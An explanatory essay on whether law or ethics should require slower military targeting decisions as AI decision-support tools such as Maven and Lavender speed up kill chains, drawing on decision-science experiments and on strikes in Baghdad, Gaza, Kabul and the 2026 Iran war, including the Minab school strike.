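# Whether law or ethics should require slower military decisions: the arguments for and against

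## What a military decision cycle is and what slowing it would mean

A military decision cycle is the repeated sequence of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting by which an armed force uses violence or holds back. A force's tempo is the rate at which it completes these cycles, usually compared with its opponent's rate. Since the early 1990s, the American armed forces in particular have worked to raise their tempo with better sensors, data links and, lately, AI software. Some lawyers and ethicists now argue that law or morality requires armed forces to slow down. Deceleration means deliberately lengthening a decision cycle or limiting how many decisions are made in a given time. It can involve several different measures, and the case for each depends partly on how much time each stage of the cycle takes.

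### From observation to attack

The best-known description of the military decision cycle is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), developed by the American fighter pilot and strategist John Boyd. A force gathers information, makes sense of it, chooses a course of action and carries it out, then observes the results and begins again. Boyd was talking about "operating inside the OODA loop" by the mid-1970s, according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, a post on Slightly East of New, a blog about his ideas, though he did not sketch the loop until the 1990s. A force operates inside an opponent's loop when it completes its own cycles so quickly that the opponent keeps reacting to a situation that has already changed. Military writers disagree about how reliably this wins wars.

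Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* points out that orientation is at the centre of Boyd's sketch of 28 June 1995. Orientation is the step at which someone works out what the observations mean. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) says machines increasingly do this work. A commander may then still decide, but using information that software has already sorted and ranked.

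Air forces use a more concrete version of the cycle. The American one divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) traces the sequence to the late 1990s, when General John Jumper wanted aircraft to hit newly discovered targets in under ten minutes. The steps belong to what the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls dynamic targeting, the pursuit of targets that nobody had planned for. Staff normally prepare planned strikes 72 to 96 hours ahead, but they may have only minutes to make the same kinds of check for a dynamic strike.

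An American strike on Baghdad on 7 April 2003 shows the steps at work. *Find* means detecting a possible target. An intercepted satellite-phone call reportedly indicated to US intelligence that Saddam Hussein, perhaps with one or both of his sons, was at a meeting in the al-Mansur district. *Fix* means confirming that the target is worth attacking and locating it precisely enough to hit. A human source reportedly backed up the intercept, but according to Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War*, the phone's coordinates were accurate only to a radius of 100 metres, an area of about 31,400 square metres. *Track* means keeping sensors on the target. Here the Americans could follow a phone, but Saddam was not necessarily with it.

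In *Target*, the step with the most tasks, staff choose a weapon, check the strike against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the list of forbidden targets, estimate the likely harm to civilians, and obtain approval. According to U.S. Air Force doctrine, this can be the longest of the six steps. Officers had estimated civilian harm months in advance for targets picked before the war. A Defense Department official told Human Rights Watch that the estimate for al-Mansur was inadequate because time was short. *Engage* covers the order to the crew and the attack itself, in which a B-1B bomber dropped four 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs. In *Assess*, staff check what the attack achieved. An American general conceded afterwards that the military had "essentially a hole in the ground" to go by, and Saddam Hussein was still alive. Human Rights Watch estimated that about 18 civilians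 died, while Iraq Body Count's *9-14 by missile strike in Mansour, Baghdad* gives a lower range in its title.

The published timings differ a little. The Pentagon gave 45 minutes from tip to impact, while Benitez puts the sighting at about 2 p.m., the bomber's diversion at 2:48 and a crater by 3 p.m. In both accounts the flight took about 12 minutes, which leaves 33 to 48 minutes, roughly three quarters of the total or more, for people to interpret the tip, plan the attack and get permission. So most of the time that a faster process could save, or a slower one add, was staff time. More time would have helped by allowing a proper estimate of civilian harm. But it would not by itself have made the phone's coordinates more precise, and anyone in the building might have left.

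### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions, while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Public debate has mostly been about autonomous weapons, but Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that decision support raises equally urgent problems.

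Decision-support systems shorten the find, fix and track steps, as well as the calculations in the target step. An algorithm can search satellite images for a vehicle and send its position to a missile unit. In 2003 a computer model was already calculating which weapon, fuze and angle of attack would achieve a strike's aim with the fewest civilian casualties. A person still has to approve the strike, and that approval becomes the slowest part of the process. Amoroso and colleagues describe this as a bottleneck, and it gives superiors a reason to rush the person approving the strike.

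An autonomous weapon can shorten the target and engage steps as well. Benitez sketches how a future one might run through the cycle after launch. The weapon searches for a target and fixes its position. It then either sends back the evidence and waits for approval or, if commanders gave approval beforehand, attacks with no further input. With advance approval, nobody spends time on the individual target, because the human decision came before anyone knew which target it would be. Military writers say a person who must approve each attack is "in the loop" and a person who supervises and can step in is "on the loop".

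A rule on speed would have to treat decision support differently from weapons already authorized to attack. It could give people who review the output of decision-support systems more time. No one reviews an attack by such a weapon once it is authorized, so the rule would have to apply to the decision to launch or require the weapon to wait for a signal before attacking.

Neither kind of software shortens the flight to a target. An Air Force general remarked in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003) that if an aircraft is 20 minutes from a target, no data link will produce a nine-minute attack. Arming drones avoided this delay because the aircraft watching the target also carried the missile.

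### How far targeting times have fallen

In the Second World War, collecting images of an air target and assembling the reports on it could take weeks or months, according to CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'*, a commentary by two academics. In the Gulf War of 1991, a newly found target might still wait a day or several days for a bomber, according to StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2003), a short item on a military-news site, though this figure is best read as a rough one. Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers exposed this delay as a weakness, because their crews fired and drove off before allied aircraft could find them. The Air Force then set about "compressing the kill chain", or speeding up the six steps from finding a target to assessing the strike.

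By the Kosovo war of 1999, staff could get from a reconnaissance image to a strike decision in as little as 12 minutes, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* reported. But approving a target in that war took 14 days on average because more than a dozen allied countries had a vote, and better sensors could do little to shorten that delay.

Recent figures from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps show a large drop in the time taken to hand off a target to a weapon system. The corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises, which began in late 2020 according to Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Maven Smart System*, helped to develop the Maven Smart System, now the American military's main decision-support platform for targeting. In early training, an algorithm spotted an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images, and handing that target off to a Marine missile system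 took 743 minutes, more than 12 hours. An officer quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* said the same hand-off took under one minute some years later. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote that AI tools can turn processes of hours or even days into seconds, as quoted in a study of such systems by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

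These figures are not directly comparable. The 1991 figure, in days, covers the time from discovery to attack, the 743 minutes cover only the passing of data, and it is unclear what Cooper's "processes" include. Several of the figures also come from officers with a programme to promote. The times do seem to be getting shorter, but handing off data in one minute does not mean a strike can be completed in one minute.

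### Four meanings of slowing

The most obvious proposal is to spend more time on each decision. A rule might set a minimum interval between the recommendation and approval of a strike, or require a second opinion before approval. Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration*, an essay by an Oxford undergraduate, suggests structured delays for particularly risky decisions and mandatory human review at the points where a conflict could escalate.

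Slowing can also mean having each reviewer make fewer decisions an hour. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the head of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency claimed 20 people at Fort Bragg had matched or exceeded the performance of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that he also described an Army goal of making 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, with one person deciding on each target, each decision would get 72 seconds. A cap of ten decisions per person per hour would allow six minutes for each.

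The time each decision takes can change independently of the number each reviewer handles. An army that capped each reviewer at ten decisions an hour could still make 1,000 an hour by employing a hundred reviewers, so the cap would allow more attention to each decision without slowing the force as a whole. A compulsory ten-minute wait would delay every strike, but it would not make the review more careful if the reviewer spent those ten minutes on other targets.

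Delaying a response to an attack is a matter for governments more than for targeting staff. A state that believes it has been attacked would wait, perhaps for an hour or a week, to learn what happened and who did it before striking back. Once it has decided to fight, it can carry out individual strikes as quickly as before.

The last option is to hold forces at lower readiness, so that they cannot act quickly even when ordered to. A government might take crews off alert or store nuclear warheads apart from their missiles, which specialists call de-alerting. The other measures rely on people following a procedure under pressure, whereas de-alerting creates a physical delay that a frightened leader cannot waive.

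Slower adoption of AI is a separate question from these. According to CNA, the US Defense Department declares in its AI strategy that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". That passage is about how soon the department should have AI, not how long an officer should think before approving a strike. A force could adopt AI early and use the time it saves for longer review, or it could rush without AI, as happened in the al-Mansur strike long before Maven existed.

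### Inherent and induced shortage of time

How far a military decision can be slowed depends on why time is short. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two causes. Inherent time shortage comes from the threat itself. Their example is nuclear early warning, where a missile typically hits less than 30 minutes after launch, and changing staff procedures cannot add to that time. Induced time shortage comes from an organisation's own choices, such as output quotas or the pace of its software. Their example is Israel's reported use of AI-generated target lists in Gaza. Anonymous Israeli sources told journalists that superiors judged reviewers by the number of targets they produced, and one source described spending about 20 seconds on each target.

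An organisation can undo an induced shortage of time by changing its own orders. Someone who faces an inherent one can only prepare better or arrange matters so that a quick decision is unnecessary. The two kinds can mix. A missile's flight time is a physical fact, but the need to decide within it arises partly from a policy of launch on warning, which means firing one's own missiles after sensors report an attack and before any warhead lands. In the al-Mansur strike, time was short both because the target might walk out of the building and because the air force prized attacks within minutes. Human Rights Watch wrote of "perceived" time constraints in the strikes on Iraqi leaders, and it is hard to tell from outside how much of the hurry was necessary.

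### Three kinds of demand and two bodies of law

People who call for slower decisions may mean that existing law requires them, that states should adopt new law requiring them, or that morality requires them whatever the law says. Amoroso and colleagues make all three kinds of claim. They hold that law and ethics already oblige armed forces to resist the desire for speed, and they also want a treaty or, failing that, changes to national doctrine and military manuals. These claims are consistent, because a treaty can spell out a duty that states have neglected.

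Each claim needs its own support. Anyone who says that current law requires slower decisions must find that duty in existing rules. A proposed new law must be acceptable to states, and someone must be able to check compliance. The moral claim might hold even if both legal claims fail, because a commander can have a duty to wait that no court would enforce. Proof that haste kills civilians would not by itself show that anyone had broken the law.

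The legal claims draw on two bodies of international law. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties fight once a war has begun, and it binds both sides whoever started it. It requires an attacker to take feasible precautions, meaning practicable steps to verify a target and spare civilians. Under Article 57(2)(b) of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the attacker must also call off an attack if the expected civilian losses would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

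The law on the resort to force governs when a state may use force at all, including in self-defence. Force used in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate, and Amoroso and colleagues add a requirement of immediacy. A government that waits to confirm a missile warning is therefore finding out whether this law permits it to use force. The time a reviewer spends on a single target is mainly a matter for the law of armed conflict.

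## How a shortage of time affects the checking of machine advice

People who review machine advice have to decide when they have seen enough. If they stop early, they approve more bad recommendations and reject more good ones, but the queue grows while they keep looking, and the target may leave. Psychologists have a simple model of this trade-off between speed and accuracy, which helps show when extra time reduces errors.

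### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model describes a choice between two options, such as "enemy aircraft" and "one of ours". A person gathers evidence bit by bit and keeps a running total that starts at zero. When the total reaches +a they choose one option, and when it reaches −a they choose the other. The drift, v, is the average rate at which the evidence moves the total towards the right answer. The noise, s, is the size of the random movements around that average. The threshold, a, is the amount of evidence the person demands before deciding. Srivastava and Leonard (2014), in *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks*, give the two standard results, here in slightly different symbols:

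error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(va/s²)

The table shows the effect of raising the threshold, first with informative evidence (v = s = 1) and then with uninformative evidence (v = 0, s = 1).

| Threshold a | Errors, v = 1 | Mean time, v = 1 | Errors, v = 0 | Mean time, v = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9% | 0.76 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 | 50% | 4 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 2.99 | 50% | 9 |

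When the evidence is informative, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 cuts the error rate from about 12% to 2% but makes decisions take about 2.5 times as long. Raising it from 2 to 3 adds roughly the same amount of time but prevents fewer than two more errors per hundred decisions.

Waiting does not help someone who has no information to judge by. If they double their decision threshold, they take four times as long and still do no better than a coin toss. A strike reviewer is in nearly this position if the screen shows only the machine's recommendation and nothing to compare it with. A compulsory pause is useful only if the reviewer can spend it checking the recommendation against something else, such as live video or a second intelligence source.

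Better evidence can also reduce the time a decision needs. If v doubles to 2 while the threshold stays at 1, the error rate is again 1.8%, and the decision takes a quarter of the time needed with v = 1 and a threshold of 2. This is the best case for decision-support software, which might present evidence so clearly that people decide both faster and more accurately. Pooling evidence can also save time. In Srivastava and Leonard's model, two people who fully pool independent evidence reach the same error rate in half the time one person needs. Two officers looking at the same machine output would gain much less, because they would share its mistakes.

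Even in the model, slower decisions are not always better. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) uses a common measure of performance, the number of correct decisions per unit of time, which usually rises and then falls as the threshold increases. With v = s = 1 and a pause of one time unit between decisions, a threshold of 1 produces about 50% more correct decisions per unit of time than a threshold of 2, but also 11 times as many wrong ones, which the measure ignores. An army that judges reviewers by output alone uses much the same measure.

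The diffusion model was built for quick judgements, and *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* reports patterns that its usual form gets wrong even for those. A strike review may last for hours, during which the evidence can go out of date. The numbers show roughly how speed trades off against accuracy, but they are not a sound basis for predicting an error rate in a real headquarters.

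### Experiments with machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject machine advice that is right. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked for both in 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received an opinion, sometimes wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

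The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, whether the advice was right or wrong, against 9.0% for the public. For trials with wrong advice alone, the study's statistical model estimates rates of 8.3% and 18.2%. Both groups rejected correct AI advice far more often, in about 45% of trials, although some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training made the cadets more discerning. The gap between cadets and the public remained after they allowed for scores in practice rounds, but they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were more familiar. Because everyone worked under a time limit, the experiment cannot show how the limit affected their decisions.

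In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 adults in the United States pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair was the same person. Participants then saw the verdict of a simulated facial-recognition system, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer. They changed their answer in 17.7% of trials after a two-second look and in 14.8% after a ten-second look. Part of this difference arose because first answers were less accurate after a shorter look and so disagreed with the system more often. Following the system mostly helped, raising average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, with the largest gain when people had the least time.

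When the system was wrong, it misled people in every condition. Accuracy on those trials fell by 44% of its starting level after two-second looks and by 31% after ten-second looks. That difference was not statistically significant, so Hua and colleagues did not confirm their prediction that hurried people would accept more machine errors. But the system made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

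Experts also sometimes accept wrong machine advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI advice. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The experts abandoned a correct first assessment for wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Under the time limit this was no more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger and the experts gave the AI's estimate more weight. Those with more professional experience relied less on the AI's advice.

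*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports no sign that people depended more on an automated aid under high time pressure. The aid was only 85% reliable, and people were more accurate without it, so they had good reason not to depend on it. Earlier studies that found greater dependence used more reliable aids and much stronger time pressure.

Time has a clearer effect when people have to look things up. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered medical questions unaided and then again with a system for searching the medical literature. Searching raised the share of correct answers from 36.1% to 64.7% under low time pressure, but only from 30.7% to 41.0% under high time pressure. Participants had no machine verdict to defer to and simply had less time to find the answer, much like an officer who has to check a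 nomination against intelligence files in a hurry.

The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people follow machine advice more blindly. There is better evidence that it makes them check the advice less well, and that is enough to make the pace of review matter. The research also suggests that extra time will help reviewers little unless they have independent evidence to examine.

### Shooting decisions and moral judgement

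Studies of decisions to shoot often vary stress or tiredness but not the time allowed. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, military personnel decided whether to fire at possible enemies, sometimes under threat of an electric shock. The threat did not change how well they told friend from foe, but they responded sooner and with less confidence. In *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight*, participants faced an opponent who drew either a gun or a phone. The threat of shock made correct shots faster in both of the paper's studies. In the second study only, it also led to more mistakes when the opponent drew a phone.

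Fatigue had a clearer effect in *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, where soldiers fired more often when they should have held fire after a mentally tiring task. Those who responded faster tended to make more of these errors (a correlation of −0.62). In the control condition, the correlation was weaker (−0.31) and not statistically significant. *Target size, self-efficacy, and stress as determinants of precision* cites a meta-analysis in which perceived pressure cut shooting accuracy by 14.8% and slightly raised the likelihood of decision errors.

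These results suggest that strain can make people act on less evidence. But stress and fatigue are different from a deadline, and deciding whether to fire a rifle is a different task from approving air strikes.

Moral judgement is harder to test than aircraft identification, because experimenters have no answer key for whether the expected civilian deaths from a strike would be excessive. Amoroso and colleagues appeal to dual-process theory, which divides thinking into fast, automatic processes and slower, analytical ones. They argue that people under a deadline tend to accept the fast answer by default. People also tend to treat the information in front of them as all there is, so someone shown a list of machine-selected targets may not make the effort to find reasons against a target.

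This is plausible, but Amoroso and colleagues offer it as an explanation of automation bias, and none of the experiments above tests whether hurried officers give less weight to civilian lives. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) gives a related warning that AI tools may reduce the judgement about civilian harm to a calculation, such as comparing an estimate with a fixed casualty limit, and that their speed and scale make this more likely. Extra time would allow an officer to consider more than the number, but would not require it.

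### The reviewer's arithmetic

If a system nominates 100 targets and one person reviews them all, the work takes about 33 minutes at 20 seconds per target and 50 hours at 30 minutes per target. One Israeli source reported 20-second reviews in Gaza, though Kahn and colleagues think reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets and 10% of them are wrong. A review that catches 20% of the 100 errors misses 80, and one that catches 80% misses 20. If the first review takes 20 seconds per target and the second takes 30 minutes, the better review prevents 60 wrongful approvals and takes about 494 more hours, or a little over eight hours for each mistake avoided. That seems worthwhile to avoid bombing the wrong person, but a force without enough staff would have to drop most of its nominations or let them go out of date.

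The catch rates here are assumptions, and no experiment described above shows that lengthening a review from 20 seconds to 30 minutes would raise the rate from 20% to 80%. Reviewers also reject sound advice, as the West Point cadets did. If they wrongly rejected 10% of the 900 correct nominations, the force would lose 90 valid targets, more than the 80 errors the careful review catches. A fair test of longer reviews would have to count both kinds of mistake.

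Reviewers who cannot keep up may also take shortcuts. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, suggest that reviewers might approve recommendations in bundles, defer to the machine without proper scrutiny, or change its settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. Reviewers who bundle or defer still formally decide, but they know less about what they are approving. Changing the settings can let the software handle more decisions with no person involved. Hill and Gerras conclude that requiring human approval throughout the process will not work in high-intensity war, and that weapons able to kill without human approval are probably inevitable.

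Hill and Gerras give a convincing account of overloaded reviewers, but it could equally support sending those reviewers fewer targets. They rule this out by assuming that reviewers cannot slow the flow of decisions. That may be true while enemy drones are arriving, but it is less convincing where commanders set the pace and can reduce the number of targets nominated.

### Two failures in air defence

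Air-defence crews are often short of time because a possible attacker is already on its way. In 2003 the American Patriot air-defence system twice fired at friendly coalition aircraft after classifying them as attacking missiles. Stewart and Hinds, a military adviser and a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), report on the ICRC's blog that an investigation found a major shortfall in the operators' training, which had taught them to trust the software.

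The opposite mistake seems to have occurred in 1988, when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues' brief account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

Telling crews to distrust the machine when time is short might have prevented the Patriot incidents, but on this account it would not have saved Flight 655. More time might have helped in all three cases if the crews had used it to check another source. But a crew that waits while a real missile approaches may not survive. For air defence, better training and clearer displays are therefore more promising than a mandatory pause. The incidents also do not prove that lack of time caused the errors, since an operator who has learned to trust the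 software may keep trusting it even with an hour to decide.

### Whether AI frees time for thought

Supporters of decision-support systems reply that AI remedies the shortage of time, because software that searches and sorts in seconds leaves people more time to think about the decision itself. For a single target, a unit that saved as much time as the XVIII Airborne Corps did on its data hand-off could add a 30-minute review and still finish nearly 12 hours sooner than before.

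Stewart and Hinds think this reply oversimplifies how targeting works. They defend tactical patience, the practice of waiting and observing before using force, and argue that it matters throughout the process, not only at the final decision. Staff learn about the enemy, nearby civilians and the weaknesses of each option as they plan an operation. Someone who receives a finished recommendation has skipped that work and is likely to understand the situation less well. They would have to redo some of it to catch up, which would use up part of the time saved. Amoroso and colleagues make a similar point about checking AI output in nuclear early warning.

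How much understanding is lost probably depends on the step. An analyst who watches a street for a week learns things that a summary may leave out, but copying coordinates between screens teaches an analyst little about the street. Stewart and Hinds do not measure the loss, and their argument is more persuasive for planning and analysis than for clerical work.

Stewart and Hinds's second objection is about what armed forces call pattern of life, the routines and movements of people around a possible target. Observers cannot learn these faster than they happen. On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone strike killed 10 civilians. The head of US Central Command said afterwards that his forces "did not have the luxury of time to develop pattern of life". Stewart and Hinds add that older video would not have helped, because the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had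 changed how people in the city behaved.

This shows that software cannot replace observation, but software may still allow more time for it. If an algorithm finds a building on Monday that analysts would otherwise have found on Thursday, the force has three more days to watch it, provided that commanders use them for that.

Waiting also gives commanders time to issue warnings, bring up other units or decide against force, and gives civilians time to take shelter or leave. These benefits depend on when the strike takes place, so faster computers do not help civilians if the strike also happens earlier.

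Reviewers have less time for each target if the number of targets grows. If software makes preparation ten times as fast, and the unit responds by sending the same reviewers ten times as many target nominations, each nomination gets a tenth of the attention it had before. AI can free time for thought in conventional targeting, but only if commanders limit the number of targets or add reviewers as that number rises.

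## Whether faster targeting has killed more civilians in recent wars

Faster targeting could kill more civilians either by making each strike more likely to go wrong or by letting a force carry out more strikes. Suppose an air force hits 50 targets a day and kills 20 civilians, an average of 0.4 per target. With better software, it hits 200 targets a day and kills 40 civilians, an average of 0.2. Twice as many civilians die each day even though each strike kills half as many on average. Longer reviews might lower the average deaths per strike without stopping the total from rising.

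Evidence on both possibilities comes from Gaza, Iran and Afghanistan. But armed forces publish little about how long they spend on each target, and much of what outsiders know comes from unnamed officials.

### Gaza from 2023

In *A mass assassination factory* (2023) and *Lavender* (2024), Yuval Abraham, a journalist for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call, described two AI systems that he said the Israeli military uses to find targets in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Abraham relied mainly on unnamed intelligence officers.

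The best-known figures for the rise in targets come from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff. He told the news site Ynet in 2023 that staff used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine had produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. He was comparing ordinary years with days of war, so the figures probably overstate what the software alone achieved.

According to six officers who spoke to Abraham, Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The military approved its lists for routine use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and judged about 90% of them correct. The officer who described 20-second reviews said that he used the time mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and that nobody required him to look at the intelligence behind the name.

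If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on the list, which suggests that careful review could have found errors. This figure does not measure how many people were killed by mistake, because the military did not strike everyone on the list. At 30 minutes a name, reviewing the whole list would have taken 18,500 hours, or a little under five weeks for 100 people working 40 hours a week. A large army could have managed that, so the shortage of time was mostly induced. Longer reviews would have helped only if reviewers had used the extra time to examine the underlying intelligence.

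Abraham's sources said commanders allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant and sometimes more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander, and that the military often bombed people at home with their families. CNA describes a limit of 100 as programmed into the two systems, but in Abraham's account officers set it. Many of the deaths the sources described had little to do with mistaken identity, and more time would not have prevented those that commanders had already decided to accept.

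Delay could also add to the deaths. Some of Abraham's sources said that hours might pass between an alert that a man had come home and the bombing of the house. By then he had sometimes left, and the bomb killed only his family. A fresh check just before the attack would have helped, but a longer wait without one would have made such deaths more likely.

The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Without the military's logs, outsiders cannot determine how long reviews usually took. Nor can they tell how many deaths hurried mistakes caused from the overall toll in Gaza, which CNA puts at more than 75,000 people, because it also includes deaths that the same orders would have caused at any speed.

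### The pace of the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American officials have been more open about using AI there. Admiral Cooper of US Central Command confirmed that his forces used AI tools to sift data so that leaders could decide "faster than the enemy can react". A Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cited five people familiar with the matter who said both militaries were using Maven.

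Maven can sort possible targets by type and rank them by importance. After an attack, it can process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. American officials value this speed because it lets the military keep hitting Iranian forces before they can recover.

The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By 11 March the Americans alone had hit 5,500, or about 460 a day. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the figure at 13,000 after a month. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, an essay calling for binding rules on such weapons, notes that the two countries said they had hit 4,000 targets in the first four days, more than in the first six months of bombing Islamic State.

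According to an article in War on the Rocks, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. That would be right if one person had made every decision in turn, starting on the morning of the attack, but many people worked on the targets at once and prepared the opening strikes beforehand. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*, which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, reports that staff reassessed and approved more than 1,000 targets within a few days, when they would once have had weeks or months. If 50 people had shared that work over five days, each would have checked about four targets a day, which is fast but allows far more than 86 seconds for each. The actual number of people is not public.

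The attackers set this pace themselves. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's armed forces before they could respond, according to the Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). That was a reason to hit many places at once, but it did not by itself justify finishing the list in days, since the United States could have checked its fixed targets for longer and then attacked just as suddenly.

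### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the compound and had separate entrances, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military when the war began.

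The New York Times reported that targeting staff had used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. It is unclear how this fits with the commercial images from 2018, which were even older but showed signs of a school.

The Pentagon began an investigation in March. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that there was still no final accounting, and by October officials planned to hold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The explanations below therefore come largely from leaks, although some of Bloomberg's sources took part in the investigation. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the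 target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence".

### Speed, outdated data and AI at Minab

The database error predated the rush to war. It went uncorrected for about seven years without that deadline, even though an analyst had noticed it. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that a US official told CNN the failures went back years. Extra time did not get the entry corrected while nobody was assigned to correct it.

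Cohen's sources also gave direct evidence that haste mattered. They said the databases carried warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. The alerts to recheck the intelligence were part of the software that staff used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If this is right, the process included a suitable check and commanders skipped it to save time.

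The check need not have taken long. A recent satellite photograph might have been enough, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. If each of 1,000 targets had needed an hour of checking, 25 people could have finished in a 40-hour week. This is only an illustration, and some sites would have needed far longer, but heeding the warnings might have required only a short delay or some extra staff.

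The Pentagon had fewer people working to reduce civilian harm than before. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of the units that did this work, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site, because planners chose not to involve it. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory. More reviewers could have given each target more attention even with the same deadline, but it is unclear whether they would have questioned the Minab site.

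The role of AI is harder to establish. Maven helped cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and investigators told Bloomberg that some staff relied on it too much. Those staff expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true if the software worked as designed but staff expected it to do something it was not built to do.

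Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, defends the software. His sources thought the compound was a deliberate target from a list the military had built over decades, and that people would have reviewed it again 24 to 48 hours before the attack. On this view, AI might have prevented the strike, because it can compare old and new images and search far more material than human analysts can. Albergotti wrote in March, and several of his sources were describing normal practice, not this strike. Later leaks support his account of where the bad data came from, but they also describe the misplaced trust in Maven.

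Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence for reasons to reject a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has caught some anomalies. Such a check could make targeting safer without making it much slower.

The table gives a rough judgement of what different changes would have done at Minab, assuming that the leaked accounts are accurate.

| Change before the strike | Probable effect |
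|---|---|
| The 2019 note reaches the main database | The school probably comes off the list, even with the same deadline |
| Commanders obey the warnings about old intelligence | Staff probably look at newer images and find the school |
| The attack starts a week later, with no new checks | Probably none |
| Staff use the same data and deadline without Maven | Uncertain; they might process fewer targets, but the Guard's navy was a priority |
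| Software compares old and recent images | It might flag the walls and playground, if someone acts on the alert |

So speed probably contributed to the strike by giving commanders a reason to skip a check. But a rule that merely delayed the attack would have been a poor remedy, and a rule against approving targets on old intelligence would have been much better.

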